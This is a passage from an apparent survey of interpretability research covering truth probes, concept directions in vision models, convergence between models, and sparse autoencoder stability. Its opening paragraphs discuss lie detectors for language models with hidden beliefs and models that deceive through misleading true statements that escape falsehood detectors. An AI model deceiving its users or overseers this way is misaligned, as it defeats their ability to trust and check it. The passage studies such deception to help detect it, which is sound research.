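Telling a model to lie may also be a poor test of whether a probe can detect a model hiding its beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' written reasoning still reached 0.82 balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs.

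A model can also deceive without saying anything false, by making misleading statements that even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models do this reliably.

### One direction, several, or a graded family

A probe trained on all domains can succeed even if there is no single general truth direction. Suppose that true and false geographical statements differ along (1, 0), and arithmetical ones along (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) would still separate true from false in both domains. Azizian and colleagues found something like this: a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each specialised probe on its own task. Their results and those of Ying and colleagues therefore conflict less than the papers'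 titles suggest.

Transfer to a domain that was absent from training is better evidence that a probe has found something shared across domains. Probes transfer to the five kinds of simple statement but mostly not to sycophantic lies. More varied training data seems to help. Ying and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) achieved robust transfer between tasks by training on more than 40 datasets.

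Ying and colleagues also searched for directions of different generality by removing them one at a time. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained again. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and several later ones at right angles to it also worked across domains. After they removed these general directions and others shared by only some domains, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate there but close to guessing elsewhere.

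The specific directions also had more useful effects on the output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along each direction while it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the two probabilities by 0.05 (about 5% in the ratio), and the general direction lowered it by 0.07 (about 7%). Both effects are small. The comparison also favours the specific directions, since most of them came from factual data, whereas the general one also came from sycophancy data. The general direction may still be only a sum that probes can find, while the model itself uses the specific ones.

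The evidence best fits a graded family of truth directions, although almost any pattern of partial transfer would fit that description. A single direction is a good approximation for short factual statements in the middle and later layers of a large model. The approximation is worse for counting, multi-step arithmetic and lies told to please someone. Even the general part isn't unique, since several directions at right angles to each other serve the same purpose. Anyone using a truth direction therefore has to check it against labelled cases of the kind they care about, but such labels don't exist for questions that people can't answer.

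## Comparisons across images, models and human judgments

A direction that separates true from false statements of one kind often fails on another kind. Images allow a similar test with concepts that are easier to check. For example, a direction for "three" can be tested on pictures of three dots, three raised fingers or a handwritten digit. Even if one direction captures a concept across all such pictures in one model, other models and people may have a different concept.

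### One concept in several kinds of picture

Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on ten changes of concept, such as from two to three or from clean to dirty. They divided the pictures for each change into kinds, such as dots, fingers, handwritten digits and computer-drawn spheres for the change from two to three.

No handwritten 3 matches a handwritten 2 in everything but the number, so within each kind they matched every "two" with a "three" in the way that made the total distance between the paired activations as small as possible. Each pair then gives a step $\Delta_k$ from one activation to the other. The *direction consistency* of a kind with $n$ pairs is

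$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\!\left(\Delta_k,\hat v_{-k}\right),$$

where $\hat v_{-k}$ is the average of all the steps except $\Delta_k$. To test transfer, they compared the steps in one kind of picture with the average step in another. A direction counted as present if its consistency was significantly higher than for pairs of pictures drawn at random.

Within a single kind of picture, 99.1% of 2,530 tests found a direction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average step equals the difference of means however the pictures are paired, so tests will find some direction unless the two means nearly coincide. The individual steps also followed the average only loosely. In one supervised model, the consistency for the change from two to three was between 0.45 and 0.59, which corresponds to angles of roughly 54 to 63 degrees.

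Transfer between kinds is the more informative test, and only 52.2% of 13,984 comparisons passed it.

| Change | Transfers between kinds of picture that beat chance |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Ancient to modern | 81.7% |
| Bright to dark | 77.2% |
| Ripe to unripe | 68.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Cooked to raw | 44.7% |
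| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that transfer works when the visual signs of the concept stay the same. A horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles show age on both faces and hands, but wetness looks much less alike on a road and a dog.

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The test was stricter for concepts with more kinds of picture, and some concepts had only 30 pictures for each side of the change, so a few of the failures may be real directions that the test missed. A direction could also pass with very low consistency. For example, the supervised model's direction for the change from two to three passed between dots and fingers with a consistency of 0.04.

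Sonthalia and colleagues use the term *fragmented linearity* for this pattern, in which a model has several directions for one concept and each works for only some pictures. The problem may be shrinking, since for all ten concepts, models whose directions were more consistent within one kind of picture also had more consistent directions across kinds. For the three concepts they plotted, a direction from one kind of picture also classified other kinds more accurately in those models.

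### Whether the shared direction comes from language

Captions could explain why some models connect different kinds of picture. The word "three" can appear beside dots, fingers and digits, even though the pictures look nothing alike. Sonthalia and colleagues published detailed results for one model of each type. Four kinds of picture allow 12 transfers, counting each direction separately.

| Model | Learned from | Two to three | Clean to dirty |
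|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | Category labels | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Masked-image model | Images only | 2 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| CLIP | Captions | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

In the masked-image model, the direction from two to three was fairly similar for dots and spheres, which look alike, but had no detectable link to the direction for fingers or digits. Images alone seem to be enough when a concept looks much the same everywhere, while captions seem to help when examples share little except the word. This interpretation is plausible, but it comes from comparing five models, not from a controlled experiment. CLIP and SigLIP also learned from enormous, varied collections of web images, which may have helped. Averaging over model families wouldn't settle the question either, because four of the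 seven masked-image models in the study were later trained on labels.

There is also a theoretical reason to want directions that transfer. Suppose that a classifier has seen two dots, three dots and two spheres, and must now recognise three spheres. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a network's activations must look like if a linear classifier trained on them is to succeed on every such unseen combination. For yes-or-no concepts, they proved that the activation must be a sum with one vector for each concept's value:

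$$f(x)=u_{1,c_1}+u_{2,c_2}+\dots+u_{k,c_k}.$$

The step from two to three is then the same vector for dots as for spheres. The steps for different concepts must also be at right angles to each other. One version of the theorem covers very small training sets, with one starting combination and $k$ others that each change a single concept, as in the example.

The proof assumes that the classifier gives exactly the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. It also shows only what success would require, not that ordinary training achieves it. They found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models partly have this additive structure, and the models with more of it were better at recognising new combinations. Fragmented directions therefore probably go along with real mistakes on unusual pictures, as well as being inconvenient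 for interpretability researchers.

### How far models agree with each other

If "tree" is a natural abstraction, different models should form similar concepts of it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text.

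Activations from two models have different coordinates, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as similar. Take $n$ pictures with captions. For picture $i$, let $N_{\text{img}}(i)$ be the $k$ other pictures nearest to it in the image model, and let $N_{\text{text}}(i)$ be the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average overlap:

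$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had neighbourhoods more similar to each other's, and better language models matched image models more closely. But the highest score between images and text was only about 0.16, which means an average of 1.6 of ten neighbours in common, compared with 0.1 expected by chance among 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

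Their theoretical argument concerns models that learn which observations occur close together. After ideal training, the dot product of two such observations is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other. If every event in the world produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and each of these identified the event, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for sentences. The two models would then have the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture contains, so the argument doesn't strictly apply to them, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

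Later work has narrowed the claim considerably. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that several similarity measures rise with network size even when the data are unrelated. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to search for the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole calculation many times, and counted only the part of the real score that exceeded almost all the shuffled scores.

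Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. It reduced the correlation between the language model's ability and a measure of how similarly the two models arrange the whole dataset from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both the scale, from local to global, and what is measured, from relations to distances.

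Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the agreement score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score for two image models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so models can still agree on the larger set. With more examples to choose from, an image model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

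When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the set as neighbours, agreement was stable whatever the set's size. Longer captions improved the match between images and text only up to 100 to 250 words, and the match remained well below that between two image models. Better language models tended to agree more with image models, but this trend levelled off in recent models when the researchers measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. Image and language models therefore probably share broad categories such as cars and birds, but this evidence gives little reason to expect them to agree on much finer distinctions, such as whether a hedge is nearer to a tree or to a wall.

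### Translating between models without a dictionary

Models that all learned from text agree much more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a passage of text into a single vector. They trained a network to translate between two models' vectors without matched pairs, using a million vectors from each model, computed from entirely different passages. The training favored translated vectors that were indistinguishable from the target model's own, recovered the original vectors when translated back, and kept their similarities to one another.

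Jha and colleagues then translated the vectors of new passages and, for each translation, looked for the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the second model. The nearest vector belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models. The average cosine between a translation and the correct vector ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

This is strong evidence of shared structure. A round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, so translation without pairs can work only if the vectors in both models form clouds with similar, distinctive shapes.

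The method was less reliable further from its training data, which came from Wikipedia and search queries. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%, with the best results for models built on the same base network. Translations to and from CLIP found the right passage between 0% and 72% of the time. Jha and colleagues also kept the best of several training runs because the training was unstable. Finding the right passage among thousands is easier than preserving a concept's boundary. Even with a cosine of 0.8, two models could easily rank borderline trees differently.

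### Why agreement between models isn't agreement with people

Two models can agree because both have learned something true about the world or because they share a flaw. Models often learn from overlapping internet data and use similar architectures. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human reasoning, which could make models look human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Image models also tend to rely more on texture than people do, so several might label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard.

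Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested whether the things models share are the things people recognise. They used 162 image models and 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they put the similarities between pictures into a matrix $S$ and looked for a smaller matrix $W$, with no negative entries, such that

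$$S\approx WW^\top .$$

Each of the 50 columns of $W$ is a dimension on which every picture has a weight, so two pictures are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. Mahner and colleagues scored how closely each dimension recurred in the other models, from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54, while repeating the analysis on the same model typically gave 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied between models.

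People looked at the pictures with the highest weights on 1,059 of these dimensions and found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, but in only 4% of the most shared ones. Of the most shared dimensions, 80% were at least partly about a kind of object or another concept, rather than colour or texture alone. This is some of the best evidence that models converge on concepts people have. Among nine models trained on the same photographs, those that used captions had no more shared dimensions than those that didn't, which counts against language as the main cause of this convergence. Captions may still help models connect a digit with raised fingers, which this analysis didn't test.

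A dimension with a theme that people can name may still match human concepts only loosely. The shared half of each model's dimensions predicted people's similarity judgments with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. The shared dimensions also contributed no more than the others to the model's own similarities. A model can therefore contain recognisable concepts while much of the similarity between its representations of two pictures comes from something else.

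### Which of three objects is the odd one out

Those human judgments came from a task in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object sets the context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. The THINGS database contains 4.7 million such judgments, from 12,340 participants according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

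People often disagree about these questions, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates the limit at 67.67% and reports that concepts from language models fell short of it. The 42% for shared dimensions is about a quarter of the way from guessing to that limit. A model's full set of dimensions, or a set fitted to human answers, might do better.

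Researchers can also infer from the judgments the dimensions that best explain them. One analysis of the human data gives 66 dimensions, which *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists with labels such as "food-related", "tubular" and "white". Du and colleagues (2025) asked two chat models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, the same kind of question. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they also obtained 66 dimensions for each model, many of them easy to interpret and strongly aligned with the human ones. However, these models had learned from human writing and feedback, and the dimensions describe their answers rather than directions in their activations.

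Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared VGG-16, an image classifier trained on human labels, with people in more detail. They simulated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer, then used the same method to fit dimensions to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones. This gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

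The correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variance in the other. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80, and the correlations declined steadily across the remaining pairs. Most human dimensions concerned what an object is or what it is used for, while the network's more often concerned appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Four other networks had the same bias towards appearance, though it was weaker in CLIP.

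Mahner and colleagues found a dimension in VGG-16 that looked like "animal". Heat maps of the important parts of a picture, and artificial pictures designed to score highly, generally supported the labels people gave to the network's dimensions. But when the researchers compared each picture's score with its score on the human animal dimension, some animals scored very low in the network, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so a classifier can use them to recognize animals. VGG-16 is an old model, but it made this mistake despite being trained with human labels, so the mistake is unlikely to be limited to unsupervised learning.

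### Typical cases and borderline cases

People see some members of a category as more typical than others. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example each item was of its category, and they consistently rated a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. A model could therefore identify the members of a category correctly and still rank their typicality quite differently from people.

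Shani and colleagues used data from the classic experiments to test whether language models categorize words as people do. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes their method and repeats parts of it. The first test groups words by the cosine similarity of their activations and compares the groups with human categories. The second ranks the members of a category by their similarity to its name, such as "robin" and "penguin" to "bird", and compares the ranking with people's typicality ratings. Shani and colleagues found that the models broadly recovered the categories but matched the typicality ratings poorly. Bolik and colleagues also found a poor match for typicality, mainly using a small model, Gemma 3 270M.

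The first test is fairly generous, because it gives the sorting method the correct number of categories in advance. The second may be too harsh, because cosine similarity uses the whole activation, which also carries information about a word's spelling, frequency and grammar. A direction fitted specifically to "bird" might rank robins and penguins much as people do. Still, the result suggests that we can't identify the birds a model represents as typical just by taking those closest to the word "bird".

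People don't always have a settled answer for a model to match. In 1978 McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people whether various items belonged to a category, and later asked the same people again. People agreed with each other and repeated their earlier answers for clear members and clear non-members, but they disagreed about items in between, and a fair number reversed their own answers. The 68% limit on the odd-one-out task doesn't directly measure how fuzzy categories are, because three unrelated objects may have no sensible odd one out.

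People disagree about borderline cases, so it is fairer to compare a direction's scores with the share of people who would apply the concept. The scores are graded, so in principle they could track that share. This disagreement justifies an intermediate "tree" score for a large shrub, but not an "animal" dimension that responds to cages, because people agree that a cage isn't an animal.

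## Sparse autoencoders and the stability of what they find

A linear probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then check which concepts the dictionary contains.

A complete dictionary would list everything a model represents at one layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the hope that such a list would let people check safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. That hope depends on there being one correct list. If there is, two searches of the same model should find roughly the same directions.

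### How the method works

An SAE processes an activation $x$ in three steps.

1. The encoder computes a score for every entry in the dictionary. It takes the dot product of $x$ with a learned vector and adds a learned offset.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. What is left for entry $j$ is its value, $z_j$.
3. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_j$ by its value and adds up the results, along with a fixed vector $b$:

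$$\hat x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j .$$

A *feature* is one entry of the dictionary and consists of a direction and the encoder's rule for when the feature is active. Dictionaries often have 16 to 64 times as many features as the layer has neurons, to make room for concepts stored in superposition.

In the original design, negative scores become zero, and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j .$$

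The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which discourages using many features or large values. Two later designs control sparsity more directly. *TopK* keeps the $k$ largest scores for each input. *JumpReLU* keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each feature.

A hypothetical layer has two neurons and a dictionary of three features: tree (1, 0), car (0, 1) and snow (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions. For the activation (3, 1), the scores before any offset are 3, 1 and −2.6.

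| Sparsity rule | Values for tree, car, snow | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty with λ = 1 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.8 | 3, 1, 0 | (3, 1) | 0 |

Under the L1 penalty, the best offset is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. Rebuilding the activation perfectly would give a loss of 0 + 4 = 4. So the penalty makes features a little weaker than they should be. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this problem.

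Language models usually write the descriptions of features, as they do for neurons. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description of a feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of them did, and the copy's accuracy was the feature's score. This test is easier than the one Bills and colleagues used for neurons, which required predicting the activation at every word. The passages that don't activate the feature are random, so a description like "legal text" could score well even if the feature responds only to one kind of legal clause.

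### Early results

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small language model and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. A year later Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The best-known of these is active when the input is about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. Features for nearby places, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, had similar directions.

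We can't tell from a few clear examples like this one what the rest of a dictionary is like, or whether a second training run would find the same bridge feature. There is also reason to suspect that the training data shape the dictionary as much as the model does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that the rebuilding error counts every part of an activation equally, whether or not later layers use it. A large enough dictionary could even give every training example its own entry.

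Braun and colleagues trained SAEs to preserve the model's output when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. In GPT-2 small, a standard SAE had about 69 features active at a time and 26,000 in use overall. An SAE trained on the output preserved the model's predictions about as well with 28 features active at a time and 22,000 in use overall. Standard SAEs probably use many features to represent information that the network hardly uses. However, the features trained only on the output weren't robust across random seeds, so a feature can affect the network's output even if a different set of features would work as well.

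### Two training runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose tested whether training a second SAE finds the same features. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, so each pair differed only in its random starting weights. The order of features in an SAE's dictionary is arbitrary, so they computed the one-to-one pairing that maximizes the average similarity between matched features. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they paired features by encoder vectors or by decoder directions, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

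Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for one layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matched directions could still classify many borderline cases differently. The share of features with the same concept boundary is presumably lower than these figures.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run had a cosine of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of letters inside longer words. Any single run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. They conclude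 that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

The 30% figure depends heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries get larger and as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training. Earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty had found more than 90% overlap in GPT-2. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) report in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that 64% of features in a small Pythia model recurred in both of two other runs when 64 were active at a time, but only 3% did when 256 were active. The layer has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features is hardly sparse. Most of the features in that dictionary were also almost never active.

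Lim and colleagues also found that six statistics from a single run can predict which features will recur in other runs, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a feature lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Features in crowded regions recurred more than isolated ones, although the team had expected the opposite because they thought every run would have to learn the isolated directions.

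### Unstable features in stable regions

When a feature from one run has no match in a second, counting matches doesn't show whether the second run lacks the feature or expresses it differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of those runs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did.

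| Type of SAE | Features active at a time | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

*Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt versions capture. The L1 design was the most stable but rebuilt the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

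Removing stable features also did much more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while stable features more often concerned phrases and broader meanings. This is fairly good news for anyone looking for a concept like "tree", but less so for anyone looking for a rare concept, because rarely active features are the most likely to change between runs.

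Gerasimov and colleagues then found that the unstable directions together occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones (59–65% of the available number, compared with about 80%), and that they occupied much the same region in every run. They suggest that each run produces different axes for the same region. This is the rotation problem that affects height and greenness in unlabelled photographs, but confined to one part of the activation space.

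A simulation shows that the explanation could work. It used 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 with random directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was reproducible.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than the evidence from the simulation. The unstable region has roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, so knowing that a feature lies inside it narrows down the feature's direction very little. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

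### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If an SAE reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE. To test each description, the language model read passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature.

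In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh random noise every time the word appeared, so the overlap wasn't because the test accepts anything.

The features themselves differed, however. In the random networks, they mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A random network still gives each word its own consistent activation, so an SAE can find a feature there that is accurately described as "the word lion". Such a feature is evidence about the text, but hardly any evidence about what the network has learned. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues could tell trained from random networks by these scores, but only in models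 with one layer. The gap in scores was also larger in the smaller Pythia models.

Stability was a better test of what a model had learned than description scores were. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, even though many features still had high-scoring descriptions. So the features that recur in the trained GPT-2 probably reflect something it learned in training.

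### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 directions they had chosen in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They made the task easier for the SAEs, for example by giving them the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. They tested TopK, JumpReLU and two variants of TopK. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest scores over a whole batch of inputs, and *Matryoshka* trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

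When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In the more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong. TopK's near-perfect result in the first version shows that the information needed to find the directions was available, so at least in that version, the other designs failed because of how they are built and trained.

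The artificial directions were active independently of each other, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations to test how well an SAE scores when it is prevented from learning properly. They made three restricted versions. The first had fixed random directions in its decoder. The second had fixed random vectors in its encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. The third, the "soft-frozen" version, had to keep every decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

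They compared these with normal SAEs on the quality of the rebuilt activations and on two standard tests. *Sparse probing* picks the single feature that best separates examples of a labelled concept, such as positive reviews, and measures its accuracy. *Causal editing* swaps feature values between two inputs. For example, giving "Paris" some of the values for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The table shows results for BatchTopK dictionaries of about 74,000 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B.

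| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The descriptions of soft-frozen features also scored almost as well as those of normal ones, at 0.88 against 0.90. The sparse probing result gives the most reason to doubt earlier claims about SAEs, because with so many features to choose from, one will track almost any concept fairly well by luck. Finding a good "positive review" feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned it in training.

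The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is slightly overstated. It relies on choosing the best of the three random baselines separately for each test. Across all the models and layers, normally trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other direction, such as a true feature. Chance alone would typically give only about 0.02, so this version can still learn a good deal. The versions with fully random parts are the cleaner comparison, and they did clearly worse at rebuilding activations and at editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against SAEs. That seems right to me, because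 the results show that the tests are too easy to establish that a dictionary is correct, not that the dictionary is wrong.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that models have a definite list of features and that SAEs recover the most common ones. They start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis that has three conditions.

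- Every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a list of $M$ "atomic" ones, with no negative values.
- Any $2K$ of the directions are clearly independent, so that no small group of them can imitate another.
- The possible inputs are varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features, at many different strengths.

They then prove that any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every activation exactly, with at most $K$ features active, must be the same list in a different order. Every exact dictionary must sometimes use at least $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ entries must sometimes use at least $2K$.

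In their example, someone looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. The single word "sidewalktree" would describe this view more briefly than two words. But to describe a tree in a field, that person would need "sidewalktree" and a word for "no sidewalk", which is no shorter than having separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". As long as the two things also occur apart, there is pressure to have a word for each.

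This theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist, and Peng and colleagues accept that such a strong conclusion could count as a reason to doubt the hypothesis. It also concerns perfect dictionaries, which nobody has. Their second theorem, the *recovery principle*, covers dictionaries that are too small. Number the features from commonest to rarest, and let $p_i$ be how often feature $i$ is active. If a dictionary of size $m$ uses the right sparsity and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, it recovers every feature for which

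$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature must be common compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary put together. The theorem also requires that for any two features, the first sometimes occurs without the second.

The guarantee is modest. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, a dictionary must be four times as large to double the number of features it is guaranteed to recover. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers. Still, the principle explains how two dictionaries can differ a lot without either being arbitrary, because they agree on the common features and differ on the rest.

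### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from about 90 million texts, and again counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

The first prediction was that many features in a small dictionary would reappear in all larger ones. Of the features in the dictionaries of size 4,096, 73% (Gemini) and 69% (Nemotron) had a match in all five larger dictionaries. This supports the theory over the common view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad features with narrower ones. The share was lower at the other reported sizes, as the Gemini results show.

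| Size of dictionary | Features also found with another random seed | Features found in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

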